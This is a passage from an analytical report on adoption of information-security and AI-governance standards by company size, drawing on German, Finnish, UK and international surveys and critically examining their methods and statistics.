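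The clearest difference was in customer demand as a reason for adopting the standard, which IT companies rated 4.37 on a five-point scale and the others rated 3.29. IT companies also cared more about market access and image. Outside IT, the top reasons were preventing incidents and legal certainty, and 13 of the 52 firms had to be certified by law, mostly under German rules for critical infrastructure. Because of these legal requirements, not every certification in the register was voluntary.

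The obstacles, by contrast, were much the same in both groups. Firms complained most about the time certification took (4.16), the need for outside consultants (3.80) and the cost (3.55). Differences in reported trouble with the standard's complexity or a lack of in-house expertise were small and not statistically significant, though one might expect non-IT firms to report more of both if IT firms understood the standard better. The absorptive capacity account could still hold, because the phone survey covered only certified firms and so left out those that had found the standard too difficult.

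The firms did have to buy in knowledge, which Cohen and Levinthal thought was hard to do. Apparently a consultant can get a company through an audit, but the company may not run its security better afterwards. Among IT companies, those that felt better protected also judged the standard a better investment, but the researchers found no such link outside IT. That would make sense if some of the non-IT firms mainly wanted to satisfy a regulator.

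Small firms also obtained certificates. Of the 125 respondents, 52 had fewer than 50 employees and nine had fewer than ten. The certificate covered only the IT department in 61 firms and the whole organisation in 54, so a register entry may refer to one department or a whole organisation.

Mirtsch (2023), in *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, surveyed German organisations through trade associations, certification bodies and chambers of commerce to learn about those without a certificate. Of the 180 usable responses, 20 came from certified organisations and 33 from organisations that followed the standard without a certificate. Three quarters of those 33 had no plans to get one. Certificate counts can therefore miss many organisations that use a standard. They seem to in Ireland, where, according to a survey of managers, 12% of firms used such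 standards and 2% had a certificate.

About fourteen years after the standard was published, 29% of the German organisations that had not adopted it had never heard of it. Most of the others did not intend to adopt it. When asked why, 42% said their customers didn't ask for it, 30% said the law didn't require it and 28% said top management saw no need or had refused. Fewer said they had no staff for it (23%) or that the costs outweighed the benefits (19%). A quarter had not thought about it yet.

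Those answers favour outside pressure over skill or cost as the explanation. But respondents could tick several reasons, and "nobody asked us" is a more comfortable answer than "we couldn't do it". The sample was also far from typical. More than a third of the 180 organisations had over 1,000 employees, and over half the respondents were quality managers, whose job is to look after standards. Organisations that lag behind would rarely have received the survey link if they had no quality manager.

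Organisations that followed the standard without a certificate also had more trouble with lack of top-management commitment, rating it 2.3 out of 5 as a difficulty, against 1.5 for certified ones. They also reported less motivated employees. With 14 certified organisations and about 22 others answering, both differences are only weakly significant, but they are consistent with the suspicion that implementation stalls without senior support.

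Mirtsch also asked adopters what would persuade more organisations to adopt the standard. Certified organisations favoured outside pressure, rating customer requirements at 4.5 and legal requirements at 4.2. Uncertified adopters rated those at 3.5 and 3.3, and gave their highest rating, 4.2, to implementation guidance, especially for small and medium-sized firms. Certified organisations have an interest in competitors bearing the same expense, while uncertified ones have an interest in avoiding it. Organisations that hadn't adopted the standard did not rate these measures, so the results don't show what would persuade them.

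Both surveys draw on Rogers's idea of a "preventive innovation", which an organisation adopts now to avoid something that may never happen. Such practices tend to spread slowly because a firm cannot see the break-ins they prevented. AI safety standards have the same disadvantage. Among certified firms, responding to a specific incident was the least important reason for adopting the standard (1.34), so few of them had waited for an incident before adopting it.

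### Large IT firms in Finland

Even large, technically skilled firms don't always adopt security standards. For *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (2026), Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen examined the websites, annual reports and press releases of 97 very large firms in Finland's IT, telecoms, electronics and media sectors. Each had at least €100 million in revenue, €200 million in assets or 1,000 employees. Only 35 (36%) held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Another seven followed the standard without one or were still being audited.

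Within this group, five of the ten telecoms firms had a certificate, as did 18 of the 45 in programming and consultancy, but only three of the 19 that made computers and electronics. Özmen and colleagues suggest that a firm with a strong brand or a dominant market position may gain little from a certificate, since customers already trust it. If so, some of the best-prepared organisations are missing from the register by choice, and not every uncertified firm is a laggard. The study relies on what firms publish, so it may also have missed certificates they did not disclose.

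### Counting users of the NIST framework

Adoption of the NIST CSF is harder to track than adoption of ISO/IEC 27001, because the NIST CSF has no certificate and so no register. The alternative is surveys, and the often-quoted one is now a decade old. In 2016 the security company Tenable paid a research firm to question 338 IT and security professionals in the United States, according to Tenable's *Trends in Security Framework Adoption*. Tenable's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption on the Rise* reports that 29% of their organisations used the NIST CSF. The figure was 37% among organisations with 5,000 or more employees and 17% among those with 100 to 1,000.

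That is a point gap of 20 and a ratio gap of 2.2, two years after the framework appeared. But the survey didn't report on firms with fewer than 100 employees, where most of the world's lettings agencies would be, and it included only organisations with an IT or security professional to answer it. Tenable sold software for checking compliance with the framework, so it had a reason to publicise high adoption. Perhaps the most useful finding is that 64% of the organisations using the framework had put only some of its recommended controls in place.

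The US government did not have better numbers. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (February 2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the nine agencies responsible for sectors such as energy, banking and water develop ways to measure use of the framework. A 2020 GAO report with the same main title found that two of the nine had done so and two more had begun.

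Two years later, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that the agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three of 16 critical infrastructure sectors and taken first steps in four. They had done nothing to find out in the other nine, eight years after NIST published the framework. Officials told GAO that some organisations lacked the knowledge and skills to use the framework or had more urgent priorities, that improvements were hard to measure precisely, and that the framework was voluntary.

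One agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, reported an increase of about 32% in the use of recommended controls at 146 water utilities. But those utilities had asked for a free assessment, so they were probably more willing to improve than utilities that hadn't.

In the more recent data from Finnish websites, eight of the 35 certified firms (23%) mentioned NIST when describing the rules and frameworks they complied with, as did six of the 55 firms that had not adopted ISO/IEC 27001 (11%). Firms that follow one framework may therefore be more likely to follow another. But the difference amounts to about four firms, and a mention of NIST on a website is weak evidence of what a company does.

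The AI RMF has no certificate either, so a deployer that follows it closely leaves no more of a record than one that downloads it and never uses it. Unless an agency starts counting users early, it could be as hard in 2031 to tell who uses the AI RMF as it was in 2022 to tell who used the NIST CSF.

### Careful before the certificate, or because of it

Certification attracts careful firms partly because it costs them less. Özmen and colleagues note that a firm that already meets most of a standard's requirements has less to change. Mirtsch and colleagues could not tell whether product innovation leads firms to certify or certification leads them to innovate, and they say that answering this would require data collected over time.

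One-off survey figures on incidents can easily mislead. In Mirtsch's survey, adopters of ISO/IEC 27001 were more likely than other organisations to report ever having had an incident affecting important information. Of the 53 adopters, 16 (30%) reported one, compared with 28 of the other 127 organisations (22%). Excluding those who didn't know or didn't answer, the shares are 47% and 28%. Mirtsch nevertheless concluded that adopters had had fewer incidents, and the Finnish study repeats the claim that certified organisations had fewer breaches.

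The corrected figures don't show that the standard is harmful either. The question had no time limit, so an incident may have happened before adoption. Adopters were also somewhat more likely to be very large, which gives attackers more to target. Organisations that monitor their systems will also notice incidents that others miss. The lettings agency, for example, could truthfully report no AI errors if nobody there checks the drafts.

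A count taken on a single date also misses firms gaining or losing certification. Nine of the 35 certified firms in Finland had obtained their first certificate in 2024 or 2025, while six others seemed to have let theirs lapse. Such a count would record the nine as adopters and the six as uncertified, but could not show whether security had improved at the nine or worsened at the six.

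## Whether the security gap grew: surveys repeated over time

Repeated surveys can show whether the gap is growing, but few include small firms. The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey does, and has appeared every year since 2016. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) now runs it with the Home Office.

### The UK survey and its few large firms

For the latest edition, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, nearly all by telephone. Ipsos picked the businesses at random from a commercial database and asked to speak to the senior person most responsible for cyber security. In micro businesses (one to nine employees), this person was most often an owner, a chief executive or another senior manager, and only 3% of these respondents had an IT job. So unlike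 Tenable's survey, this one could include the twelve-person lettings agency.

Only about 0.6% of UK businesses with employees are large (250 employees or more), so a proportional sample would include about a dozen large ones. Ipsos therefore interviews many more and gives each of their answers less weight in the overall figures. The 2025/2026 sample had 1,154 micro businesses, 507 small ones (10 to 49 employees), 296 medium ones (50 to 249) and 155 large ones.

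The sample still includes few large firms. If 30% of them report something, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for micro businesses. Between 2024/2025 and 2025/2026, the share of large businesses that trained staff in security rose from 76% to 84%, but DSIT could not rule out chance. The same 8-point rise among micro businesses would be statistically significant.

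The survey also has a low response rate, which DSIT's technical report puts at 13% after adjusting for unusable records, down from 27% in the 2020 survey. If firms that care about security are more willing to talk about it, all the rates it reports are too high, and the gap could change because a different mix of firms answered. DSIT points out that low response rates are often a poor guide to bias. But the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) criticised how DSIT communicates uncertainty and recommended that it state margins of error plainly.

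### Cyber Essentials among large and small businesses

In the survey, the share of large businesses that said they adhere to Cyber Essentials rose from 21% to 35% in one year, while the share of small businesses rose from 5% to 12%. Both rises are statistically significant.

Certificate counts provide a check. DSIT has released them quarterly since January 2024, and CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) divides them by the number of UK businesses with employees in each size group. CyberSmart sells security services, so it benefits from interest in the scheme, but its counts for the year to March 2025 add up to 37,300 certificates, close to the official figure of 37,298 in the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)'s *Cyber Essentials brochure*.

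| | Large | Small | Point gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2024/2025 | 21% | 5% | 16 points | 4.2 |
| Survey, 2025/2026 | 35% | 12% | 23 points | 2.9 |
| Certificates per 100 businesses, 2024 | 43.6 | 5.7 | 38 points | 7.6 |
| Certificates per 100 businesses, 2025 | 48.0 | 6.7 | 41 points | 7.1 |

In both sources, the gap widened in percentage points but narrowed as a ratio, though by different amounts. The survey's 7-point widening has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, assuming the previous year's samples were about as big. On the survey alone, the gap between large and small businesses might not have widened, and the fall in the ratio could also be due to chance. The certificate counts have no sampling error because they are not a sample.

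The counts also suggest that the survey exaggerated the growth. Certificates rose by about 4 per 100 large businesses and 1 per 100 small ones, while the survey showed rises of 14 and 7 percentage points. If 12% of small businesses were certified, they would hold about 26,000 certificates, but organisations of that size obtained only 16,237 in the year to June 2026. Some respondents may follow the scheme without a certificate, and others may be mistaken. In the survey, 18% did not know whether their organisation adhered to Cyber Essentials, its more demanding version Cyber Essentials Plus or ISO/IEC 27001.

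Certificate counts can overstate the share of businesses that are certified. A large company can hold several certificates for different parts of its business, so the share of large businesses with at least one is probably below 48%. CyberSmart also divides all certificates by the number of private businesses alone, so any certificates held by charities, public bodies or sole traders inflate the rates. The true percentage-point gap between large and small businesses is probably between the survey's figure and CyberSmart's.

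### The smallest businesses

Micro businesses are the best guide to the floor, because 81% of UK businesses with employees are that small. Since only 5% of all businesses in the survey reported Cyber Essentials, the rate among micro businesses must be roughly 2% or 3%. The counts put it lower:

| Certificates per 100 businesses | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
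| Large | 40.4 | 51.6 | 11.2 |
| Medium | 17.6 | 23.8 | 6.2 |
| Small | 5.2 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Micro | 0.99 | 1.44 | 0.45 |

The certification rate grew fastest among micro businesses, rising by 45% compared with 28% among large ones, so the ratio of the large-business rate to the micro-business rate fell from 41 to 36. But large businesses gained 11 certificates per 100 businesses while micro businesses gained less than half of one, so the gap widened from 39 to 50 percentage points. Micro businesses would reach 10% in about ten years if their rate kept growing by the same percentage, but would need nearly 40 years if they kept adding the same number of certificates each year.

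The minimum level of security has therefore barely changed. CyberSmart also estimates that organisations renew only 85% to 90% of certificates each year, so the scheme must recruit thousands more organisations a year to stay the same size.

### Security practice without the certificate

A business can have good security without a certificate, so the survey also covers specific practices. The share of micro businesses using two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, rose from 35% to 43% in a year. Large businesses, which had little room left to improve, stayed at about 90%, so the gap narrowed from around 55 points to 47.

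Small businesses went the other way on planning and paperwork:

| Small businesses that had | 2024/2025 | 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed their security risks in the past year | 48% | 41% |
| A formal security policy | 59% | 52% |
| A continuity plan covering security | 53% | 44% |

DSIT describes these falls as a return to the levels of 2023/2024, when the share of small businesses that had assessed their risks was also 41%. Either small firms improved for a year and then fell back, or the 2024/2025 sample happened to contain more careful ones. Small firms appear to be falling behind if the comparison starts in 2024/2025, but their rate of risk assessment is unchanged if it starts a year earlier.

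DSIT also asks about 15 controls in four size groups, which makes 60 comparisons from one year to the next. Even if nothing had changed, about three of them would look significant at the usual 95% level. The rise in two-factor authentication is more convincing than most because the sample of micro businesses is large and use of several other technical controls rose at the same time.

The survey's longer series show little progress. The share of businesses reporting controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers fell from 29% in 2020/2021 to 21% in 2024/2025, then rose to 24% in 2025/2026. Because nearly all businesses are micro or small, this share mostly measures security at the low end. One control probably keeps it low, since only 34% of businesses had a policy of installing software updates within 14 days, while over 60% had each of the other four. DSIT sampled from a different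 business database from 2022/2023 onwards and began to offer the survey online, so part of the fall since 2020/2021 may come from the change in method.

Awareness of Cyber Essentials by size goes back equally far. In a written answer to Parliament, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces, the government gave figures from the 2021 survey, the one DSIT now calls 2020/2021:

| Had heard of Cyber Essentials | 2020/2021 | 2025/2026 |
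|---|---|---|
| Micro | 12% | 14% |
| Small | 22% | 25% |
| Medium | 45% | 56% |
| Large | 50% | 64% |

The awareness gap between large and micro businesses grew from 38 points to 50, and large businesses went from 4.2 times as likely to have heard of the scheme to 4.6 times. This is the clearest sign of widening in the survey because both measures grew. But DSIT asked only half the sample about awareness in 2025/2026, and about 80 large businesses answered, so the margin of error for them is about 11 points. Awareness among businesses overall also fell for several years after 2020/2021 before recovering, a dip the table doesn't show.

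Even the 14% figure for micro businesses may be too high. Some respondents probably said they had heard of a scheme because its name sounded official. In the same survey, 22% of businesses said they had heard of the Software Security Code of Practice, which the government had launched a few months earlier for companies that make or sell software. Only 17% said they had heard of Cyber Essentials, which was over a decade old.

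### Following the same organisations

Each Breaches Survey interviews a new sample, so it can't show whether the firms that were behind last year have caught up. DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) returns to the same organisations where it can. It ran five times between 2021 and 2025 and covers medium and large businesses and charities with annual income above £1 million, so the agency is too small to be included.

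Adherence to Cyber Essentials among these businesses rose from 14% in 2021 to 30% in 2025. Part of the rise may reflect better-informed respondents, since the share who didn't know which standards their organisation followed fell from 26% to 11%. Excluding those respondents, adherence rose from 19% to 34%, so most of the rise remains.

The survey's more unusual result is how often organisations drop a practice. DSIT compared each organisation's first interview with its second and reported a "positive change" of 44% and a "negative change" of 17% for security risk assessments. These percentages only make sense if 44% of the organisations that had not done an assessment started and 17% of those that had done one stopped. DSIT divides the first by the second to get a "rate of change" of 2.59 and treats any figure above 1 as a sign that organisations are improving.

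That figure can be above 1 when nothing is improving overall. Take 100 organisations, of which 72 do risk assessments. If 17% of the 72 stop, that is 12 organisations. If 44% of the other 28 start, that is also 12. The total stays at 72, close to the 71% of businesses that reported a risk assessment in 2025. In general, the share settles at

gain ÷ (gain + loss)

where gain is the percentage of non-users who start and loss is the percentage of users who stop. With threat intelligence, meaning information about likely attackers and their methods, the figures are 21% and 37%, and the formula gives 36%. That was exactly the share of businesses paying for it in 2024, although DSIT reads the same figures as more negative change than positive.

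DSIT publishes only the ratio of gain to loss for each size of business, but that is enough to calculate where each group would settle if it continued at the same pace:

| Practice | Medium businesses | Large businesses | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five Cyber Essentials controls | 66% | 67% | 1 |
| Risk assessment | 67% | 81% | 14 |
| Security monitoring tools | 68% | 84% | 16 |
| Vulnerability audit | 53% | 74% | 21 |
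| Formal checks on suppliers' security | 25% | 50% | 25 |

Medium and large businesses are converging on basic technical controls. The gap is largest for practices that must be repeated every year, such as audits and supplier checks. On these figures, medium businesses lag partly because they don't keep practices up. Neither lack of awareness nor the first-time cost of a practice would explain that. Most of the AI RMF's advice also involves repeated work, such as checking a sample of an AI assistant's replies, so deployers that start following it may well stop.

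The calculation is rough. Only 94 large businesses took part in 2025, and DSIT found no significant difference between sizes in how often organisations gained or lost a security standard. The report also gives two figures for that ratio among large businesses, 1.65 in the text and 2.23 in a table. Some apparent changes may have arisen because a different employee answered the second time. According to DSIT's technical report, 46% of the organisations that had agreed to be contacted again did not complete the 2025 survey. If organisations that let their security slip are less willing to be interviewed again, the survey understates the losses.

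### International surveys

The World Economic Forum has published the most dramatic figures on what it calls "cyber inequity". Its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* reports that 35% of small organisations described their cyber resilience as inadequate, seven times the share in 2022, while the share among large organisations had nearly halved. Taken at face value, these figures show that the gap widened.

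But the Forum finds many of the executives and security specialists it surveys through its own networks, and few twelve-person lettings agencies have anyone in them. The small organisations that answer are therefore unusual, and the kind that answers may change from year to year. A sevenfold rise to 35% also implies a starting point of 5%. If the group had 60 small organisations, that would be three respondents, so a few different answers in 2022 would have changed the result considerably. The answers are also opinions, and an organisation that learns more about its weaknesses may rate itself lower while its security improves.

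Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes security figures by firm size from much larger, representative samples. But its surveys of how businesses use technology normally exclude firms with fewer than ten employees.

### Guidance, news or customers

Repeated surveys can't show what caused a change, but these offer some clues. In the Breaches Survey, 58% of businesses recognised at least one piece of government security guidance, and 38% of those, or about one business in five overall, said they had changed something as a result. Among businesses that knew of guidance, medium ones were more likely than micro ones to say they had acted on it (49% against 36%), as the theory of absorptive capacity would predict. Respondents were reporting their own actions, and the share who had seen guidance and done nothing rose from 39% to 46%.

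Guidance written for small firms doesn't reach many of them. Only 13% of micro businesses and 17% of small ones had heard of the National Cyber Security Centre's Small Business Guide. When DSIT asked businesses where they looked for security advice, 1% named the centre without prompting. Small firms told interviewers they relied on their IT provider or, in one case, the owner's grandchildren.

Guidance alone is also unlikely to explain a sudden rise in Cyber Essentials, because the scheme had existed since 2014. Heavy news coverage of attacks on well-known British retailers in 2025 is another possible cause. In the longitudinal survey, 61% of businesses said that reports of incidents had helped to improve their security, up from 52% a year earlier. But the shares that credited in-house experts, regulators, insurers, customers and their own incidents also rose, by 6 to 8 points. Respondents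 may have become more willing to agree with every item on the list, so the increase for news is weak evidence that news in particular had an effect.

Organisations that have been attacked seem to tighten their controls, but they are hardly more likely to seek a certificate. Among organisations that had suffered a harmful incident, the ratio of gains to losses for the five Cyber Essentials controls was 2.5, compared with 1.1 among those with no incident. For holding a security standard, the ratios were 1.6 and 1.5, respectively. The growth in certificates therefore probably has some cause other than attacks.

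The best evidence on that cause is the reasons organisations give when they apply for a certificate. The annual number of certificates grew by about 13,200 in the two years to June 2026, and about 8,100 of the increase (61%) came from organisations that applied "to give confidence to our customers". Those that needed the certificate for a commercial or government contract accounted for another 19%, and those that wanted to improve their security in general accounted for a further 19%. Insurers required only 2% of the certificates in the latest year.

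CyberSmart classes reassuring customers as a voluntary reason, but notes that firms giving it may feel the same pressure as those with a contract clause. That pressure seems to be increasing. In the Breaches Survey, the share of large businesses that required their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26% in a year. The sample is the same 155 firms, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but the increase is statistically significant and fits the reasons applicants gave.

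Only some lagging firms have customers who ask for security certification. A bank will ask a small software supplier about Cyber Essentials, but tenants don't ask their lettings agency for a certificate. If ISO/IEC 42001 spreads in the same way, deployers that sell to large companies will adopt it before those that serve the public directly, regardless of how much harm their AI systems could do.

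## Who follows AI safety guidance: surveys of deployers

The Breaches Survey asked UK businesses about AI for the first time in 2025/2026, and it reached firms as small as the lettings agency.

### AI in ordinary UK businesses

According to DSIT, 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools, 4% were in the process and 6% were actively considering it. Another 19% might adopt AI but had no plans to, and 45% thought it was not relevant to them. Adoption was higher among medium businesses (39%) and large ones (45%). Nearly all UK businesses have fewer than 50 employees, so the rate among those firms must be about 20%, a little under half the rate among large businesses. Four times as many businesses use AI as report having Cyber Essentials, the most basic security certificate.

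DSIT asked businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI whether they had security practices to manage its risks. Only 24% did, while 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no such plans. Some of these businesses were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet, which lowers the 24% figure. But even if every "yes" came from a business that had already adopted AI, only about 35% of adopters would have any such practices.

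DSIT's report doesn't break these answers down by business size, but medium and large businesses have so little weight in the total that the 24% must be close to the rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees.

The question covers only security. It would count a rule at the lettings agency against pasting tenants' bank details into a chatbot, but probably not a rule that somebody reads every drafted reply, which may matter more to the tenant.

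The 24% may also be too high. An owner or manager usually answered for a small firm, and managers don't always know what their staff use. If the agency's receptionist writes emails with a free chatbot and tells nobody, the owner could honestly say that AI isn't relevant to the business. The survey would then leave out some of the firms with the least control over their AI.

In follow-up interviews, a large travel and tourism business told DSIT that the government "needs to establish a standard [AI] framework". NIST had published the AI RMF almost three years earlier. The business may have wanted a British or binding framework, or may never have heard of NIST's. A small administrative firm said it would want AI to have the equivalent of an accountancy qualification before using it on its spreadsheets. That would be a form of product certification, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide.

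### A comparison by company size

The most detailed comparison of small and large companies comes from a survey by Gradient Flow, which publishes a technology newsletter. Between February and May 2025 it collected 351 responses online, 91% of them from organisations with operations in the United States. It analysed 316 of these, excluding organisations with no active interest in generative AI. The smallest size category runs up to 500 employees, which groups the lettings agency with some firms classed as large in UK statistics.

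| Share of companies that had | Up to 500 employees | 501 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy on acceptable uses of AI | 55% | 81% | 77% |
| A role or office for AI governance | 36% | 64% | 62% |
| Yearly staff training on safe AI | 41% | 79% | 59% |
| A plan for responding to AI incidents | 36% | 62% | 51% |
| A process for following new AI rules | 51% | 70% | 72% |

Small companies trail the largest on all five measures, by 15 to 26 points. But mid-sized companies are ahead of the largest on four of the five, including by 20 points on training, so governance does not simply improve with size. This may be partly because employees of very large companies don't know what other divisions do.

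These percentages are probably based on only 50 to 60 small companies. Small companies made up 32% of all respondents, but the overall averages Gradient Flow reports imply that they gave only about a sixth of the answers it analysed. Presumably many of the organisations it excluded were small. With so few small companies, the gap between small and very large companies would have a margin of error of about 16 points even in a random sample. The 26-point gap in governance roles is therefore probably real, but the 15-point gap in incident plans could be due to chance.

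The sample wasn't random either. Gradient Flow recruited people through its own newsletter, industry partners, advertising and the newsletter of the survey's sponsor, Pacific AI, which sells AI governance tools. People who read a newsletter on AI governance probably work for more careful companies than average. This is likely to be most true at small companies, because few of them employ anyone who reads one. If so, the real gap is wider than the table shows.

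The sponsor also had a reason to want the survey to find a gap. Pacific AI's press release, *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), highlights weak AI governance at small companies and then recommends Pacific AI's free AI policies as especially useful to smaller organisations. Gradient Flow, which ran the survey, publishes a statement of editorial independence.

Gradient Flow's most striking figure, the share of small companies that monitor their AI systems in production (in everyday use), is also its least reliable. The summary of findings gives it as 9%, and the conclusion gives it as 29%. The figure for all companies is 48%, which is odd because only about a third of the companies analysed had any generative AI in production. Some of the others may have been monitoring older kinds of AI or describing their plans. Companies with nothing in production have nothing to monitor,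 so part of the gap on this measure only reflects small companies having deployed less.

The respondents were also not typical deployers. Just 31% said their organisation used AI without building it, while 35% said it did both and 21% said it only built AI. Unlike the lettings agency, most of these organisations built AI, which probably explains why the most common obstacle to governance was pressure to get products to market quickly (45% overall and 54% among small companies).

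Among the other obstacles, large companies complained about lacking knowledge more often than respondents overall (42% against 33%), while small and medium companies complained more about money (40% and 39%). It is unexpected that small companies didn't complain most about knowledge, but this fits the theory of absorptive capacity. Under Cohen and Levinthal's idea of lockout, companies with the least expertise may not notice that they lack it. Another possible explanation is that large companies attempt harder things.

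### Knowing a standard and following it

Gradient Flow also asked what companies' development teams had learned about laws and standards. About 14% of small companies reported familiarity with most of the major standards. Among all respondents, 30% named the NIST AI RMF. The figures were higher among technical leaders, such as engineering managers and chief technology officers, at 40% for the AI RMF and 31% for ISO standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. But a company whose engineers have been trained on ISO/IEC 42001 may still be far from certification.

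Simons and Broniatowski, whose simulated lender had trouble connecting the framework to people with authority, start from the premise that organisations' awareness of the AI RMF exceeds their adoption of it. They cite Kolo (2025), a study of what helps and hinders "RMF" adoption in mid-sized enterprises, but give no figures from it. This support is limited because "RMF" may refer to NIST's older framework for securing information systems, and because mid-sized enterprises aren't the least mature deployers. The gap is still plausible, since practice lags behind policy in every survey that asks about both.

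How wide the gap looks depends heavily on the survey question. When Gradient Flow asked directly, 65% of respondents said their organisation trained employees every year in the safe development and use of AI. When it asked which governance practices they had adopted, 22% named regular AI literacy training. Among technical leaders, the two figures were 62% and 8%. The two kinds of training aren't identical, but many respondents apparently said yes when asked directly about training but didn't think of it when they saw a list of practices. Most of the figures in the table above come from yes-or-no questions, so they are probably somewhat high.

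Company disclosures show a similar pattern. The Thomson Reuters Foundation gathered data on 1,000 companies in 13 sectors, of which 48% disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines (Fowler, 2026, *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*). Among those with a strategy, 76% reported oversight by management, but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required employees to acknowledge them. These groups make up about 36% and 20% of all the companies, respectively.

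Disclosures are a weak guide to what companies do, and Fowler sometimes treats a lack of disclosure as a failure to act. For example, she writes that 97% of companies did not consider the environmental impact of their AI systems when deciding on deployment, but some may have considered it and published nothing. Publishing a principle is also easy, and large listed companies have investors who read such documents, so disclosure can rise quickly without much change in practice. Fowler cites a count showing that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing a material AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Small private firms have no such audience, and a register of disclosures would miss them altogether.

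The 2024 survey by Reuel and colleagues, which covered only large companies, shows the clearest contrast between policy and practice. Of these companies, 9% reached the top level on the organisational score, which measures processes and governance, but 0.8% did on the operational score, which measures safeguards in use. No company reached the top level on both, and the average operational score was about 35 out of 100.

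Part of that contrast comes from the scoring. Companies earned partial credit for a half-built process, in steps of 25 points, but none for a half-built safeguard. A company that was halfway through everything would get an organisational score of 50 and an operational score of zero. These companies' processes are probably further along than their safeguards, as Reuel and colleagues conclude, but the size of the difference in scores isn't informative.

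Their survey also suggests why some deployers may never read the guidance. It found that 88% of companies held the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. A deployer with that view has little reason to read a framework about its own duties. Yet 72% also thought that employees and end users were critical for spotting and reducing risks such as invented answers and data leaks. Executives seem to have wanted staff to catch errors without considering the company responsible for them.

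The surveyed companies had lawyers, compliance departments and, in 52% of cases, a cross-disciplinary team for responsible AI. Small firms may rely on the developer even more, since they have nobody to assign the work to, but Reuel and colleagues didn't survey them.

### Whether safeguards are spreading

Two series have tracked AI safeguards over time, and both show an increase. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) gives an average maturity of 2.3 on a four-level scale, up from 2.0 a year earlier. McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. The 2026 edition added a dimension to the scale for controls on agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions by themselves. Organisations scored poorly on it, so the rise may have been larger on the old scale.

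An average can rise because the leaders improved, the laggards improved, or both. McKinsey doesn't report the scores by company size, but it found that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI, particularly in an AI governance role or an internal audit or ethics team, averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function. That 0.8-point gap equals more than two years of progress at the latest year's pace.

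These results don't show that the lettings agency should appoint an AI officer. Governance is part of the score, so naming an owner may raise it directly. Organisations that take AI risk seriously also tend to both appoint someone and do the rest of the work. Every respondent had responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment, so the survey would have missed most organisations where nobody does, and its score of 1.8 is not a lower limit for deployers.

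The share of respondents who named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier rose from about 50% to nearly 60%, even as average maturity rose. Organisations may be discovering how much they lack as they begin the work, which may also explain the complaints from large companies in Gradient Flow's data. AI systems became more complicated over the same period, so organisations may not have learned fast enough to keep up.

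The second series shows a much larger jump. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), 37% of respondents had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. A year later, the Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) put the share at 64%, made up of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that did so once. As with the Forum's figures on cyber resilience, a different mix of respondents could account for some of the 27-point rise. Some of it is probably real, because AI was a much more prominent security topic by late 2025.

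Only the Forum's earlier edition gives a figure for small organisations. It reported that 69% of them lacked adequate safeguards for deploying AI securely, and said that this was widening cyber inequity. Among all respondents, 37% had a process and 63% did not, so small organisations were only 6 points worse than average if the Forum used the same question for both figures. In its 2024 data, the Forum also defined "small" as annual revenue under $250 million, a limit far above the revenue of a twelve-person letting agency.

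The surveys that compare companies by size have done so only once, and those that track change over time don't break it down by size. They support a gap between small and large companies in 2025, but not the claim that it is widening. The Breaches Survey could eventually show change by company size if it keeps asking about AI. If every business that planned to introduce security practices for AI did so within the year, the share with such practices would rise from 24% to 62%. Small firms' use of security risk assessments rose for a year and then fell back, which suggests that many won't carry out their plans.

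### Do small deployers need fewer safeguards?

A governance gap matters less if small deployers use AI less and for less important things. They do use it less. In Gradient Flow's survey, 19% of the largest companies had several generative AI systems in production, compared with 4% of small ones. Among small companies, 73% planned only one or two new uses in the next year, while 27% of large companies expected to launch more than five.

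A firm with one AI tool hardly needs an office of AI governance, so the 26-point gap on that measure in the table of practices is little evidence about risk. The firm still needs to tell staff what they may use the tool for and train them to check its output. The gaps with the largest companies on those two practices are 22 and 18 points, and having few AI systems does less to justify them.

In the UK, about 20% of businesses with fewer than 50 employees use AI. If 24% of those users have security practices for it, roughly 15% of all such businesses use AI without any. About 45% of large businesses use AI, so the share using it without security practices would also be roughly 15% if two-thirds of those users had them. If fewer than two-thirds do, a large business is more likely than a small one to be using AI without security practices, even though large businesses that use AI are more careful.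 The Forum's figure of 64%, which comes from a different population, would make the two groups almost equal.

Companies with more AI uses also seem to find it harder to govern them all. Reuel and colleagues found that companies that identified more relevant risks tended to have a smaller share of their safeguards fully in operation. A mature deployer with forty AI systems may have several that nobody has properly tested. The bank in the running example might check its lending assistant thoroughly while a marketing team uses an AI system that the model-risk staff have never seen.

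The UK has about 1.4 million businesses with employees, so the Breaches Survey implies that around 300,000 have adopted AI tools. Because fewer than 4,000 of these are large, any regulator or trade body that wants to reach most organisations using AI has to reach small ones.

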